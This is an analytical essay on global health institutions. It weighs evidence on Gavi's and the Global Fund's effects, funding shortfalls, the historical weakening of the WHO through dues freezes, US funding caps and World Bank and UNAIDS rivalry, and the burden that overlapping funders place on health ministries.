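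Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, answer the complaint about price. A vaccine is worth far more than it costs to make, so a buyer loses much more if a firm refuses to supply it than by overpaying a little. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% chance that the firms would refuse the lower price. They concede that the 4% figure depends on what else Gavi could have done with the savings, and that at least one of the firms would probably have accepted less. By 2020 Gavi paid $2.90 per dose, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more.

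Kremer and colleagues also estimate what the commitment achieved by comparing pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over much the same period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The comparison probably overstates the commitment's effect, however. Snyder and colleagues had warned in 2011 that a change in funding priorities and early doubts about safety slowed the introduction of rotavirus vaccine. Kremer and colleagues also say that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Another reason for caution is that Kremer, Levin, Snyder and Berndt all sat on the expert group that advised on its design.

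There is good evidence that a large sum, paid on firm terms, brought the vaccine to poor countries quickly. The earlier version took nine years to get from rich countries to the first Gavi-eligible country, but the delay almost disappeared for the new versions. It is unclear whether the same sum spent through ordinary purchasing would have done as well. The commitment also covered only part of the cost, and Snyder and colleagues calculated that Gavi would have to find another $6.3 billion to buy the full target for ten years. The method nevertheless became a model for COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries.

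### How the Global Fund controls its grants

The Global Fund supports whole programmes, including medicines, tests, clinics and staff, so it needs other ways to keep track of its money. A country applies through a coordinating committee made up of government officials, civil society groups, people living with the diseases and local donor representatives. Independent experts review the application, and the board decides whether to approve it. The grant agreement names a principal recipient, often the health ministry but sometimes a charity or a UN agency. The recipient is accountable for the money and can pass some of it to smaller organisations.

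The Global Fund has no offices in the countries it supports. It hires local agents, mostly accounting firms, to check spending and reported results. It pays in instalments, and the size of later instalments depends partly on whether the recipient has met agreed targets.

Held and colleagues count the coordinating committees among the innovations that global organisations brought to national governments. This arrangement has a clear advantage over aid that passes only through a ministry, because money can still reach people whom a government would prefer to ignore. A senior official told Held and colleagues that civil society had made it possible to address issues in the AIDS response that many governments found too sensitive. The drawback is a second set of committees, reports and audits alongside the government's own.

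Payment for results can also tempt recipients to exaggerate. Gavi once paid governments for each additional child they vaccinated, and critics accused some governments of inflating the figures. Outside audits can only partly solve this problem, because auditors often start from the same clinic records.

The boards follow a similar principle, that those who pay for a programme and those who carry it out should decide on it together. Recipient governments therefore have as many votes as donor governments at Gavi and almost as many at the Global Fund. Both boards also include civil society and companies, which have no vote in the Assembly. Membership can also depend on payment. Devex's *Gavi pledges fall short about $2.9B as US pulls out* links to a report that the United States lost its seat on Gavi's board after it withheld its funding.

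Vaccine manufacturers hold two seats at Gavi, which is hard to justify because they sell to it. MSF found that the people who designed the pneumococcal commitment did not know what the vaccines cost to make, which weakens the possible defence that manufacturers bring this knowledge.

### Gavi's effect on vaccination and deaths

Gavi estimates that the vaccines it supports have prevented more than 23 million deaths since 2000, including 2.2 million through vaccinations given in 2025. These totals come from models that compare expected deaths with and without the vaccines. Many of these deaths would have occurred years from now. Girls vaccinated against human papillomavirus today, for example, would mostly have been at risk of cervical cancer as adults. The models assume that the children would have gone unvaccinated without the programme, although some governments might have bought the vaccines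 themselves or found another donor.

Jaupart and colleagues tried to measure what Gavi added to what countries would have done anyway. They compared 51 countries that were eligible for Gavi throughout with 37 lower-middle-income countries that never were, using data from 1995 to 2016. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. In its basic form the equation is

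y<sub>ct</sub> = α<sub>c</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + βD<sub>ct</sub> + γX<sub>ct</sub> + e<sub>ct</sub>

where y is the vaccination rate in country c and year t. D is 1 if the country was eligible for Gavi in that year and 0 if it was not. The term α captures lasting differences between countries, δ captures changes that affected all countries in a given year, X contains income per head and population, and e is the remaining error. The effect of Gavi is β, provided that the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Jaupart and colleagues checked the years before 2000 and found no sign that the groups were already drifting apart.

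They found that Gavi raised coverage with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus by 12 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Measles vaccine coverage rose by about 9 points. Deaths of children under five fell by 12 per 1,000 births, or about 12%. The increase in coverage also appears in household surveys, which do not depend on clinic records that governments might have inflated.

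The direction of these results is more certain than their size. When Jaupart and colleagues also controlled for schooling, urban population and political rights, the effects on coverage fell by roughly half, to 6.8 points for the combined vaccine and 5 for measles. They considered these extra controls appropriate for deaths but not for vaccination, so their headline estimates for coverage leave them out. They also repeated the analysis with only the richer eligible countries and the poorer ineligible ones, which are more alike. The effect on coverage held up, but the effect on deaths shrank to 5 per 1,000 births and was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 countries in that comparison, a real effect could easily go undetected.

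Their estimate that Gavi saves a child's life for $118 is not credible. They also put the number of lives saved at about 9 million and Gavi's spending at just under $1.5 billion a year from 2013. Four years of that spending alone comes to more than $600 per child saved, which would still be a very good use of aid.

Other studies used different comparisons and found smaller effects. Dykstra and colleagues, whose work Jaupart and colleagues discuss, compared countries just above and just below Gavi's income threshold and found little or no significant effect for four of five vaccines. Jaupart and colleagues attribute this to the small number of countries near the threshold. When they applied their own method to similar countries, they found a significant effect about half as large as their main one. Gavi began supporting different vaccines in different countries at different times, so Shastry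 and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, compared countries and vaccines that had support with those that did not yet have it. On average, support for a vaccine raised its coverage by 3 percentage points and reduced child deaths from the diseases concerned. This does not contradict the larger figure outright, because Jaupart and colleagues measured the effect of everything Gavi did in a country, including its help for health services.

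Gavi very probably raised vaccination rates and saved many lives. But these studies all compare Gavi with its absence, not with a WHO that had received the same money and the same freedom to sign contracts. They support the claim that the funds did what the WHO did not do, but not the stronger claim that the WHO could not have done it. Jaupart and colleagues also note that vaccines benefit everyone and reward coordination across borders, so a separate fund may work less well in other fields.

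### A harder question for the Global Fund

Such a comparison is harder to build for the Global Fund. An income threshold separates countries that are otherwise fairly similar, but the Global Fund also gives money according to how much disease a country has, so the countries it supports differ from the rest in the outcome a study would measure. The United States also started its own large AIDS programme, PEPFAR, in 2003, a year after the Global Fund began. The two paid for treatment in many of the same places, so a fall in AIDS deaths there could be due to either.

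The Global Fund's own figures do not solve this problem. For its latest fundraising round, it said that $18 billion would help to save up to 23 million lives, according to Malaria Consortium's *Global Fund's Replenishment highlights need for diverse sources of funding*. That figure is a forecast, and it includes lives saved by work that governments and other donors also fund. It therefore cannot show what the Global Fund itself would add, or whether the same grants would achieve less through another organisation. This makes the case for vertical initiatives easier to test for vaccines than for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, where treatment often lasts for years and depends much more on clinics and staff.

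### Whether the funds draw staff from general care

A fund for one disease can harm care for other diseases. If it pays for well-equipped HIV clinics, nurses may leave general clinics to work there, and managers may spend their time on the donor's reports. Patients with other illnesses then wait longer, even though the fund's own results look excellent. In half the Ebola interviews and 40% of the HIV interviews, people told Held and colleagues that vertical (single-disease) programmes had often led to the neglect of health systems as a whole. The countries at the centre of the 2014 Ebola outbreak had received years of aid for particular diseases but still lacked the capacity to contain it. Held and colleagues otherwise view the new organisations favourably, but they recommend that funders move money from disease programmes to general health services.

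The results for Gavi count against the strongest form of this objection. Jaupart and colleagues measured child deaths from all causes, so a large loss of care for other illnesses should have reduced or cancelled the benefit, and in their main analysis it did not. They also found no significant effect in either direction on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, which Gavi did not target. Some of Gavi's rules also encourage general services. For example, a country could receive pneumococcal vaccine only if it already reached 70% of children with the combined vaccine, which requires a working system of routine care. Gavi's general support for health services appeared to raise vaccination rates more per dollar than its spending on new vaccines, though Jaupart and colleagues say this is partly because it spent so much more on the vaccines.

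A vaccination, however, takes a nurse a few minutes, while HIV treatment needs staff, laboratories and drugs for the rest of a patient's life. Evidence that Gavi did little harm to other services therefore has little bearing on the Global Fund. Child deaths are also a poor measure of how adults with diabetes or high blood pressure fared. A better test would measure staff numbers and patient visits in general clinics before and after a large grant arrived, and compare them with those in districts that received no grant.

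### Whether a separate fund protects income

Supporters also expect a fund with visible results to keep its donors more reliably than an organisation with a broad mandate. The latest replenishments tested this during the sharpest fall in aid on record. The table shows the pledges in billions of dollars.

| Fundraising round | Target | Pledged or secured | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2019 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 100% |
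| Global Fund, 2022 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 87% |
| Global Fund, 2025–26 | 18.0 | 12.65 | 70% |
| Gavi, for 2026–30 | 11.9 | just over 9 | about 76% |

The first two rows come from Aidspan, which monitors the Global Fund. For the third, the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) reports that pledges to the fund fell by 14% while total aid fell by 23% between 2024 and 2025. The 14% is measured against an adjusted figure for the previous round. Against the $15.7 billion donors originally announced, the fall is 19%, much closer to the fall in total aid. Donors have also become slower to pay. By March 2026 the Global Fund had received 86% of what they owed from the 2022 round, compared with 92% and 95% at the same stage of the previous two rounds.

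Much of Gavi's total is not newly pledged money. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026) counts $1.6 billion that donors moved from a pool for pandemic vaccines, and about as much again from earlier pledges, unspent funds and investment income. Donor Tracker's *Beyond the headline* (2026) puts new pledges at only $6 billion. Gavi (2026) announced that it had cut its planned spending to $10 billion but kept its goal of preventing 8 to 9 million deaths. It will take several years to tell whether the unchanged goal reflects real savings or an optimistic forecast.

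Both funds depend heavily on a few governments. France cut its pledge to the Global Fund by 58%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. The United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, Malaria Consortium reports, but that is still more than a third of the total. The United States was also about to complete its withdrawal from the WHO, so a fund can sometimes keep a donor that the WHO loses.

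The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused Gavi of neglecting vaccine safety and stopped US funding for it in 2025, although Congress had approved the payments. B.T.'s *USA frigiver økonomiske bidrag til global vaccinealliance* (2026) reports that the government said in July 2026 it would release $600 million after all. Gavi had measurable results, but a minister who disputed the value of its work could still interrupt its funding.

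The WHO cut its budget for 2026–27 by about 21% from the original plan, while Gavi's planned spending is 16% below its first target. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the funds had only modest protection against the aid cuts. The WHO could also make up some of its losses by raising its members' dues, which neither fund can do.

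## Whether governments weakened the WHO before its rivals appeared

Critics and defenders of the funds both assume that creating them made a large difference to the WHO. On the third reading, it did not, because powerful governments decide how strong a central body will be. When most of its members want things those governments do not, they keep it short of money and authority, then work through other organisations. On this view, fragmentation results from the central body's weakness, and merging the newer organisations would not make it stronger.

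David Fidler, a scholar of global health law, made a version of this argument in Think Global Health in November 2021, shortly before the Assembly met to consider a pandemic treaty. Supporters hoped the treaty would commit governments to cooperate, but Fidler argued that governments had reportedly violated or manipulated existing law during COVID-19, including the WHO's constitution and the International Health Regulations, and that nobody had explained why they would treat a new treaty better. In his view, commitment has to come before law. States accepted the ambitious regulations of 2005 because they already wanted to act together, and because the United States was then promoting global health and the great powers were not serious rivals, which was no longer the case by 2021.

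Fidler's article also contains some evidence against the simplest form of the third reading. He points out that the regulations allowed states to ignore the WHO's advice on travel, so some of the apparent defiance was lawful. He thinks treaties on the ozone layer and tobacco worked because they dealt with well-defined problems that had known solutions, so the type of problem matters as well as the will of powerful states. The favourable conditions he credits for the 2005 regulations also produced the Global Fund, which he praises, and the same governments that gave the WHO stronger rules put most of their new money elsewhere.

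If the third reading is right about the funds, we would expect governments to have weakened the WHO before Gavi began in 2000 and the Global Fund in 2002. We can partly test this against the history of the 1980s and 1990s.

### The budget freeze and the American cap

In 1980 the Assembly voted to freeze members' dues in real terms, so they could rise with prices but no faster. According to the People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, the freeze took effect with the 1982–83 budget, and donors pressed for the same policy across the United Nations. This was more than ten years before the freeze that Seitz dates to 1993.

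Part of the reason was that former colonies had joined the WHO as they became independent, and by the 1970s developing countries could outvote the rich ones. In 1977 the WHO published a list of essential medicines that everyone should be able to get at affordable prices. A year later, its conference at Alma-Ata in Soviet Kazakhstan called for primary health care for all and a fairer distribution of health between countries. The historian Brown (2020) argues in *The United States and the World Health Organization* that the American government saw these steps as signs that rich countries had lost control of the Assembly. Kanazawa (2020), in *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, summarises a similar view from the sociologist Nitsan Chorev, who argues that the Reagan administration thought developing countries had too much weight in UN forums and preferred to work through the World Bank, where richer members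 have more votes.

The Kassebaum amendment, an American law of 1985, capped American payments at 20% of the budget of the UN and each of its agencies from the 1987 fiscal year, unless they gave members votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The United States owed 25% of the WHO's dues, so under such a system it would have had a quarter of the votes. *Implications of Reductions in U.S. Funding* (1986), a briefing by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the WHO expected $544 million in dues for 1986–87, including $136 million from the United States. The cap would cost it 5% of the total, or $27 million, and it expected to lose another $8 million because of a separate law on the federal deficit. Together, these losses were about a quarter of what the United States owed. WHO officials thought they could manage by suspending low-priority programmes, but the Director-General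 feared that other large contributors would follow.

Brown says instead that the United States refused to pay because the latest list of essential medicines went against the interests of American drug companies. This does not explain the cap, which applied equally to the agencies for farming, aviation and weather. It may help explain how the State Department applied the deficit law. The department planned smaller cuts for agencies it considered responsive to American interests. Five of them were to lose 2.15%, while the WHO was to lose the full 4.3%. The Director-General complained that the United States had singled out the WHO, which the department denied. But American diplomats told GAO that the essential drugs programme was among those the United States supported with voluntary money, so the government was not simply hostile to it.

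The pressure seems to have brought some change. *The World Health Assembly Should Get Back to Health*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that the Reagan administration later certified that the WHO met Congress's requirements for full funding. The commentary urged Congress to delay the money anyway. The United States was still behind on its payments in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *World Health Organization* put the expected American arrears at almost $20 million in 1996, and the Los Angeles Times' *Rx for an Ailing Health Agency* reported that the country had not paid its 1997 dues either.

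Third World Network suggests that the long-standing limit on dues was a deliberate attempt to keep the WHO small. The main contributors did mean to limit its budget, but they did the same to other UN agencies. This points more to a general dislike of bodies where they could be outvoted than to a plan specific to health.

Voluntary money filled the gap. In 1986–87 the WHO had $543 million in dues and $437 million in other contributions, and in 1988–89 these other contributions exceeded dues for the first time. The American diplomats said that their government set no priorities for the regular budget and expressed its preferences only through voluntary contributions. So more than ten years before Gavi existed, governments were already holding down the regular budget and adding money they could direct themselves.

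### An earlier rival

The WHO also faced strong competition long before the funds. *Contesting focality in global health governance* (Gatti, 2024) traces the WHO's relations with the World Bank from the 1970s, when the Bank began to finance population control, nutrition and sanitation. At first the two mostly worked together. They ran a programme against river blindness in 11 West African countries, and in 1973 the Bank agreed to take WHO representatives on the missions that prepared its population projects. The Bank made its first loan for basic health services in 1981, to Tunisia, and by 1988 it had approved 45 health projects.

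The World Bank, UNICEF, the American aid agency USAID and the Rockefeller Foundation doubted that poor countries could afford the Alma-Ata programme, and in 1979 they backed a cheaper alternative. This "selective" primary health care concentrated on vaccination, oral rehydration for diarrhoea, malaria drugs and breastfeeding. Donors liked it because the results were quick and easy to measure, and Gavi later attracted them for the same reason.

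Gatti describes the Bank as the leader of this coalition and a growing threat to the WHO. Kanazawa, who used the Bank's archives, found a slower and less hostile process. The Bank's health staff saw themselves as mediators between the two approaches. Some of the evidence for this is their own recollections, but their early loans to Tunisia and Kenya did support primary care.

The WHO's own planning also contributed to the split. The organization had not worked out what "health for all" would cost, and poorer countries had doubts as well as rich ones. After famine and debt hit much of Africa in the mid-1980s, member states began to ask for a reassessment. Nigeria's delegate told the Assembly that scarce resources should not go to "wasteful and prestigious programmes". The World Bank recommended that patients pay fees and that private insurers and clinics play a larger role, and it made some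 loans conditional on such reforms.

In 1993 the Bank moved further into the WHO's field when its annual *World Development Report*, titled *Investing in Health*, advised governments on health policy. The report proposed that states pay for a limited set of services, chosen by comparing each service's cost with the disease it prevents. It measured disease in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the healthy years they lose to disability. WHO officials contributed to the report, but most readers saw it as the Bank's.

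By the mid-1990s the World Bank's health commitments were about $2.35 billion, twice the WHO's grants, according to Gatti. Governments have to repay the Bank's loans, so these figures overstate how much it gave, though probably not how much it influenced finance ministries. The Bank did not gain this position through better results. In 1997 it acknowledged that only 17% of its health projects had contributed to development objectives, Gatti reports.

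Gatti argues more broadly that other organisations contested the WHO's leadership almost from the start. If so, rivals did not appear only after governments had weakened a dominant WHO. From the 1970s, the limits on the WHO's budget and the growth of other organisations reinforced each other.

### How the WHO lost the lead on AIDS

These changes are clearest in the case of AIDS, where the leading organisation changed twice in sixteen years. The WHO started late. Halfdan Mahler, its Director-General until 1988, first thought the disease was a problem for rich countries, the Belgian scientist Peter Piot recalled in an interview with the historian Victoria Harden (Piot and Harden, 2009). In 1986 Mahler brought in the American epidemiologist Jonathan Mann to run what became the Global Programme on AIDS. Mann raised money quickly and sent some of it, along with staff, to every African country.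 The programme was close to being a vertical initiative inside the WHO, since it answered only to the Director-General, had its own governing board and was funded largely by voluntary contributions.

The programme also tried to control others' work on AIDS. In 1987 it demanded that governments and everyone else working on AIDS follow the WHO's global strategy, and it made itself the only channel for AIDS money from donors to countries. Dean Jamison, the head of the World Bank's health department, warned Mann that this might deter donors. The Bank had lent the WHO an economist and a demographer that year to help model the epidemic's effects. Kanazawa found that WHO staff were too busy to see the demographer for more than a few minutes, and that the demographer then advised the Bank to proceed on its own. In 1992 the Bank lent India $84 million for AIDS alone.

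The United Nations Development Programme also started a separate AIDS programme, and USAID wanted more control over AIDS money, according to Merson and Inrig. Mann had fallen out with Mahler's successor, Hiroshi Nakajima, who stopped him from working directly with countries. Mann resigned in 1990, and Michael Merson took over the WHO's programme.

By then the criticism had spread to the whole organisation. In 1993 the health policy scholar Gill Walt wrote of a crisis over the WHO's authority, with complaints about bureaucracy, costs and an opaque budget (Global Health Watch, *Financing the WHO*). The press was harsher, and *How WHO went from health to sickness* (Doyle, 1995) called the crisis the worst, financially and politically, in the organisation's history. Nakajima was a frequent target, but the members had re-elected him in 1993 after a bitter dispute.

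At the Assembly that re-elected him, major donors pressed for a larger role for other UN agencies on AIDS, and the members unanimously agreed to a review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Review of Global AIDS Strategy Planned*. A year later, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed a joint programme sponsored by six agencies, including the WHO. This programme, UNAIDS, replaced the WHO's own AIDS programme in January 1996, with Piot as its head.

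People involved gave different reasons for the change. In *UNAIDS Presentation*, Fleming (1996), who headed the White House AIDS office, explained the American view to a presidential advisory council. She said critics found the WHO's programme too weak at the grass roots and too focused on medical problems, surveillance and vaccines. Other agencies had filled the gaps, which led to overlaps and competition for money. Piot thought donors were unhappy with the WHO as a whole and with Nakajima, and much less with the AIDS programme. He said the Nordic countries were especially dissatisfied, and that Sweden and Uganda supported an approach that went beyond medicine. Piot had worked in the programme, so he may have judged it kindly, while Fleming was defending a decision her government had backed. But both describe governments that had lost confidence in the WHO.

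These governments still wanted a central body for AIDS, but they did not want it to be the WHO. They disagreed about how strong it should be. Piot recalled that Britain wanted a global centre of expertise with no presence in individual countries, while the United States wanted a strong secretariat whose country offices ran programmes. Under the resulting compromise, the WHO remained one of six sponsors but lost the leadership and much of its control over AIDS policy. It also lost control of some of the data, because Piot insisted on having his own epidemiologists.

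UNAIDS could coordinate the response to AIDS but had little money to spend on it. Its 1996 budget was about $60 million for work in 112 countries, or roughly half a million dollars per country. That June its board asked for more work on access to antiretroviral drugs, which UNAIDS could not have bought on any scale. The Global Fund took on this kind of financing in 2002, and its design fits Sridhar and Woods's explanation that donors preferred funds they could control. By then the WHO had not led the AIDS response for six years, so the Global Fund took little from it directly, though the fund probably ended any prospect that money for mass treatment would pass through the WHO.

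### Six regional offices

The WHO was also never very unified, because its six regional offices answer partly to the governments that elect their directors. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* describes this arrangement as a political compromise from the organisation's founding. Brown adds that the United States supported a regional structure to keep its influence over public health in the Americas.

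Piot estimated that the Director-General controlled only about a quarter of the WHO's money and staff, and said that regional directors usually tried to stop initiatives from Geneva. The head of the African office thought warnings about AIDS were exaggerated. The GAO briefing provides a rough check on Piot's estimate. The WHO spread the expected American cuts proportionally across the organisation, with 32% falling on headquarters and 68% on the regions, which suggests headquarters had about a third of the money from dues.

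This gives the third reading some support, since governments built a divided organisation from the start. But less powerful governments benefit from the division too. The regional structure gives health ministers in Africa or South-East Asia a director whom they chose and can hold to account. It also allowed useful experiments, including the Americas' joint fund for buying vaccines. These countries would have lost some of these benefits under a stronger headquarters.

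### Whether the funds then made matters worse

According to *WHO Elections*, donors and governments set up parallel organisations because they thought the WHO could not or would not do certain things. The events of the 1980s and 1990s support this explanation, but they do not show how the new organisations later affected the WHO. The evidence on that is mixed.

Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became Director-General in 1998, chose to work with the WHO's competitors. Gatti credits the WHO under her leadership with bringing together the alliances that became Gavi and Roll Back Malaria, partly to reduce competition and keep itself indispensable. In Brown's view, the World Bank promoted the creation of Gavi, which undermined the WHO's authority. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation may help found a partnership on terms it would not have chosen. Gatti also thinks the WHO regained some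 of its standing in these years. It negotiated its first treaty, on tobacco control, and later reclaimed its role as coordinator.

Its finances moved in the other direction. The figures below combine two sources, which may not count exactly the same items.

| Two-year budget | Share of WHO funds from outside dues | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | 45% | People's Health Movement |
| 1988–89 | More than 50% | People's Health Movement |
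| 1998–99 | 49% | Sridhar and Woods |
| 2008–09 | 77% | Sridhar and Woods |

The share had already reached about half before Gavi and the Global Fund existed, and was still about half ten years later. It then rose steeply in the decade when the two funds began. The freeze on dues made this second rise possible but does not explain its timing, since dues had been under tight limits for almost twenty years. The figures also do not show that the funds caused it. Governments and the Gates Foundation gave much of the extra money directly to the WHO, and might have done so without Gavi. My best guess is that the rise and the funds both grew out of donors' preference for targeted spending.

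*Between Coordination and Competition* (But, 2026), a student thesis at Leiden University, argues more directly that rivals did harm. It divides the history of AIDS governance into four periods and concludes that the WHO struggled most to lead and produce coherent policy from 2002 to 2010, when fragmentation was highest. The WHO did better when the organisations had ways to coordinate, such as the joint sponsorship of UNAIDS. The thesis treats 1986 to 1995 as a baseline before fragmentation, although the World Bank, USAID and the United Nations Development Programme were all running their own AIDS work by the early 1990s. Its comparison therefore probably overstates how much changed when UNAIDS and the Global Fund arrived.

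The WHO's earlier weakness is a good explanation of why donors looked elsewhere, but the funds may then have deepened that weakness.

### The American withdrawal

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026, which shows how much damage a single government can do without creating a rival. The dispute went back to April 2020, when President Trump froze American funding while his administration reviewed the WHO's part in "severely mismanaging and covering up the spread of coronavirus", as Brown recounts. In 2026 the United States again cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, along with its failure to reform.

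Fidler's account of early 2020 partly supports the first complaint. Director-General Tedros praised China while WHO staff suspected that China was hiding evidence of spread between people. But the WHO had also asked China to confirm reports of an outbreak and begun to inform its members while they still had time to prepare. The complaint about reform is harder to separate from the members' own choices, because governments control the budget and regional structure that critics most want to change.

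The WHO lost its largest voluntary contributor. The Center for Global Development attributes a 35% gap in the WHO's budget to that withdrawal, later cuts and lower expected contributions from other funders. The WHO told its members it would cut its staff by a quarter in 2026. According to Duke Global Health Institute's *WHO at a Crossroads* (2026), Merson and Shenglan Tang called in April for much more extensive reform than the WHO had attempted.

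The American government has replaced its WHO membership with bilateral agreements under its America First Global Health Strategy. Think Global Health lists the strategy among seven new or revised initiatives that health ministries must now handle at once, each with its own priorities and reporting. These agreements can fund services in the countries that sign them but cannot set rules for other countries. The United States also renewed its support for the Global Fund, where donors can block decisions they oppose, but left the WHO, where it had one vote among more than 190.

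## How much duplication there is, and why the organisations are hard to merge

Governments, the WHO and most reformers say global health suffers from duplication, but they rarely measure it. Kates and Wexler's survey of fourteen bodies allows a rough count, which depends heavily on what one counts.

### Counting by topic and by function

Kates and Wexler chose seven health topics and recorded which ones each body treats as a core focus. By this count, the bodies' work appears to overlap a lot. Ten of the fourteen focus on strengthening health systems, meaning general capacity such as staff, clinics and supply chains. Six focus on maternal and child health, six on pandemic preparedness and five on malaria. The WHO adds one to every total because its mandate covers health as a whole.

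The overlap is smaller when the bodies are compared by function as well as topic. The table below combines the survey's lists of topics and functions. Its figures are upper limits, because a body that gives technical assistance may not give it on every topic it covers.

| Topic | Bodies with a core focus | Finance countries | Give or fund technical assistance | Shape markets | Set norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
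| HIV | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tuberculosis | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Malaria | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Family planning and reproductive health | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Maternal and child health | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Health systems | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Four bodies work on HIV, but only the Global Fund finances countries' HIV programmes. Unitaid helps bring new products to market, while UNAIDS and the WHO provide guidance, advice and data. Two bodies finance malaria work, but Gavi pays for the vaccine and the Global Fund pays for mosquito control, tests and treatment. For pandemics, CEPI develops vaccines, Gavi keeps stockpiles and the Pandemic Fund pays countries to prepare.

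Kates and Wexler see more overlap in technical assistance and market shaping. Even in these areas, some of the organisations work through one another. The Global Fund gets most of its tuberculosis products from a purchasing facility that Stop TB runs, and when Gavi and the Global Fund buy advice from UN agencies, the survey counts it under both the buyer and the provider. A better measure of duplication would be how often two organisations send advisers to the same ministry on the same subject, but the survey does not cover this.

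Health systems are the clearest case of duplication. All six financing bodies support them, often in the same countries. Seven of the ten bodies list the health workforce as something they support, and four list supply chains. Each starts with the services its own programme needs, so Gavi strengthens those that deliver vaccines and the Global Fund those that treat its three diseases. A clinic could end up with one good system for tracking vaccines, another for tracking supplies for those three diseases, and none for its other medicines.

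The survey's choice of fourteen bodies also affects the result. It shows no duplication in research and development because CEPI is the only developer it includes. But several other organisations develop medicines and vaccines for poorer countries, including the Medicines for Malaria Venture, the TB Alliance and the International Vaccine Institute. A reform panel that Ghana's president helped set up lists all of these and CEPI as candidates for merger or closure, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Accra Reset's Plan For Health Sovereignty Includes Closing Some Global Health Bodies*.

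### What one health ministry has to handle

Even if no two funders pay for the same thing, a ministry has to deal with all of them. Kates and Wexler count 148 countries that can receive money from at least one of the six financing bodies. Of these, 53 are eligible for four or more, and two for all six. All 56 countries that qualify for Gavi also qualify for the Global Fund.

The table below shows what this means for an invented low-income country that is eligible for five of the six.

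| Funder | How the country gets the money | Length of grant | What the government has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi | Support for particular vaccines, plus a cash budget for health services | 5 years | Part of the price of each dose |
| Global Fund | An application from a national committee, by disease | 3 years | Rising health spending, and a growing share of programme costs |
| GFF | An investment case or costed plan | Usually 3 to 5 years, starting at any time | No fixed share, but encouragement to spend more |
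| Pandemic Fund | A proposal in a funding round | 3 years | A commitment that counts towards the proposal's score |
| IDA | An allocation that depends partly on a rating of the country's policies against 16 criteria | Grants of 3 to 5 years, loans over much longer periods | Repayment of the loans |

Five-year and three-year cycles begin in the same year only once every fifteen years. Over fifteen years, this ministry would prepare three rounds for Gavi, five for the Global Fund, three to five each for the GFF and IDA, and one for the Pandemic Fund, which has closed its later rounds to countries it has already supported. That makes 15 to 19 rounds. The total may be a little lower, because the GFF often combines its grants with World Bank financing.

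Suppose Gavi, the Global Fund, the GFF and IDA all moved to the same five-year cycle but kept their own procedures. The ministry would still face 13 rounds. If these funders accepted one joint application, the ministry would face four rounds, including the one for the Pandemic Fund. Agreeing on a common application would save much more work than aligning the calendars.

The funders also compete for governments' own budgets. In 54 countries UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, adds two dollars for every dollar the government spends on reproductive health supplies. A UNICEF scheme matches spending on supplies for mothers, newborns and children one for one. The Pandemic Fund wants its grants overall to draw in four dollars from countries for each dollar it gives. A minister with $1 million to spend could attract $2 million for contraceptives or $1 million for children's medicines. At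 the Pandemic Fund's ratio, the same $1 million would accompany a grant of $250,000. If the minister spends it on diabetes, none of these schemes adds anything. Each offer makes sense by itself, but together they pull domestic money towards topics the funders have chosen.

These duties grow as countries become richer and their grants end. A country can stay in Gavi's last phase for eight years before it has to pay for everything itself. So far 19 countries have left Gavi, though two later qualified again, and seven more are in the last phase. The Global Fund expects 35 countries to stop receiving its country allocations when its next grant cycle ends. Kates and Wexler warn that some countries will lose support from several organisations at about the same time, since each organisation sets its own schedule.

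These figures exclude audits and progress reports. The Global Fund's local agents check only its own grants, so a ministry with five funders must satisfy the other four separately. The Ghanaian-led panel complains that the present system uses up scarce government capacity on "planning, reporting and compliance" (Accra Reset). That is plausible, but the number of rounds is only a rough guide to the burden. One large application may take more work than several small ones, and a funder that asks for a detailed plan may leave the ministry with something useful.

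### Why decades of complaints changed little

The global health initiatives have drawn published criticism for decades. In *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives*, Witter, Palmer and colleagues (2025) asked why so little has changed. They reanalysed material from a study that they and others carried out between February and July 2023 for a reform process called the Future of Global Health Initiatives. The study drew on 271 documents and 335 participants in 66 countries. The researchers held 76 interviews at global level and 63 in Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa, and gathered other views through regional consultations, meetings and an online survey. Witter, Palmer and colleagues sorted this material by which actors had power, how governance and money constrained them, and how they framed the problem.

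The organisations are hard to merge mostly because of their incentives. The initiatives and the UN agencies are partners in many programmes but also compete for the same donors, so none of them gains much from giving up a task. Witter and colleagues found that government and private funders have the power to force change. Several of these funders were worried about how the system worked but had not acted together, because the initiatives serve their interests well. The study's participants also said that single-issue campaign groups in rich countries were influential.

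Recipient governments have seats on the boards, but in practice the initiatives answer mainly to their funders. Their controls are designed more to track money than to improve national health systems. Participants said some important boards were "engineered for stasis". Many also complained that initiatives were not open enough and that some claimed too much credit for results.

These are opinions, and the way the researchers found their participants may have favoured critics. The reform process's secretariat drew up the first list of people to approach, and those people then suggested others. Only 57 of the 335 participants, about one in six, came from recipient governments, although these governments bear the burdens described above. Some people may have been counted twice. Still, the explanation fits Sridhar and Woods's argument about control, since donors who chose the funds to gain control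 would have little interest in merging them.

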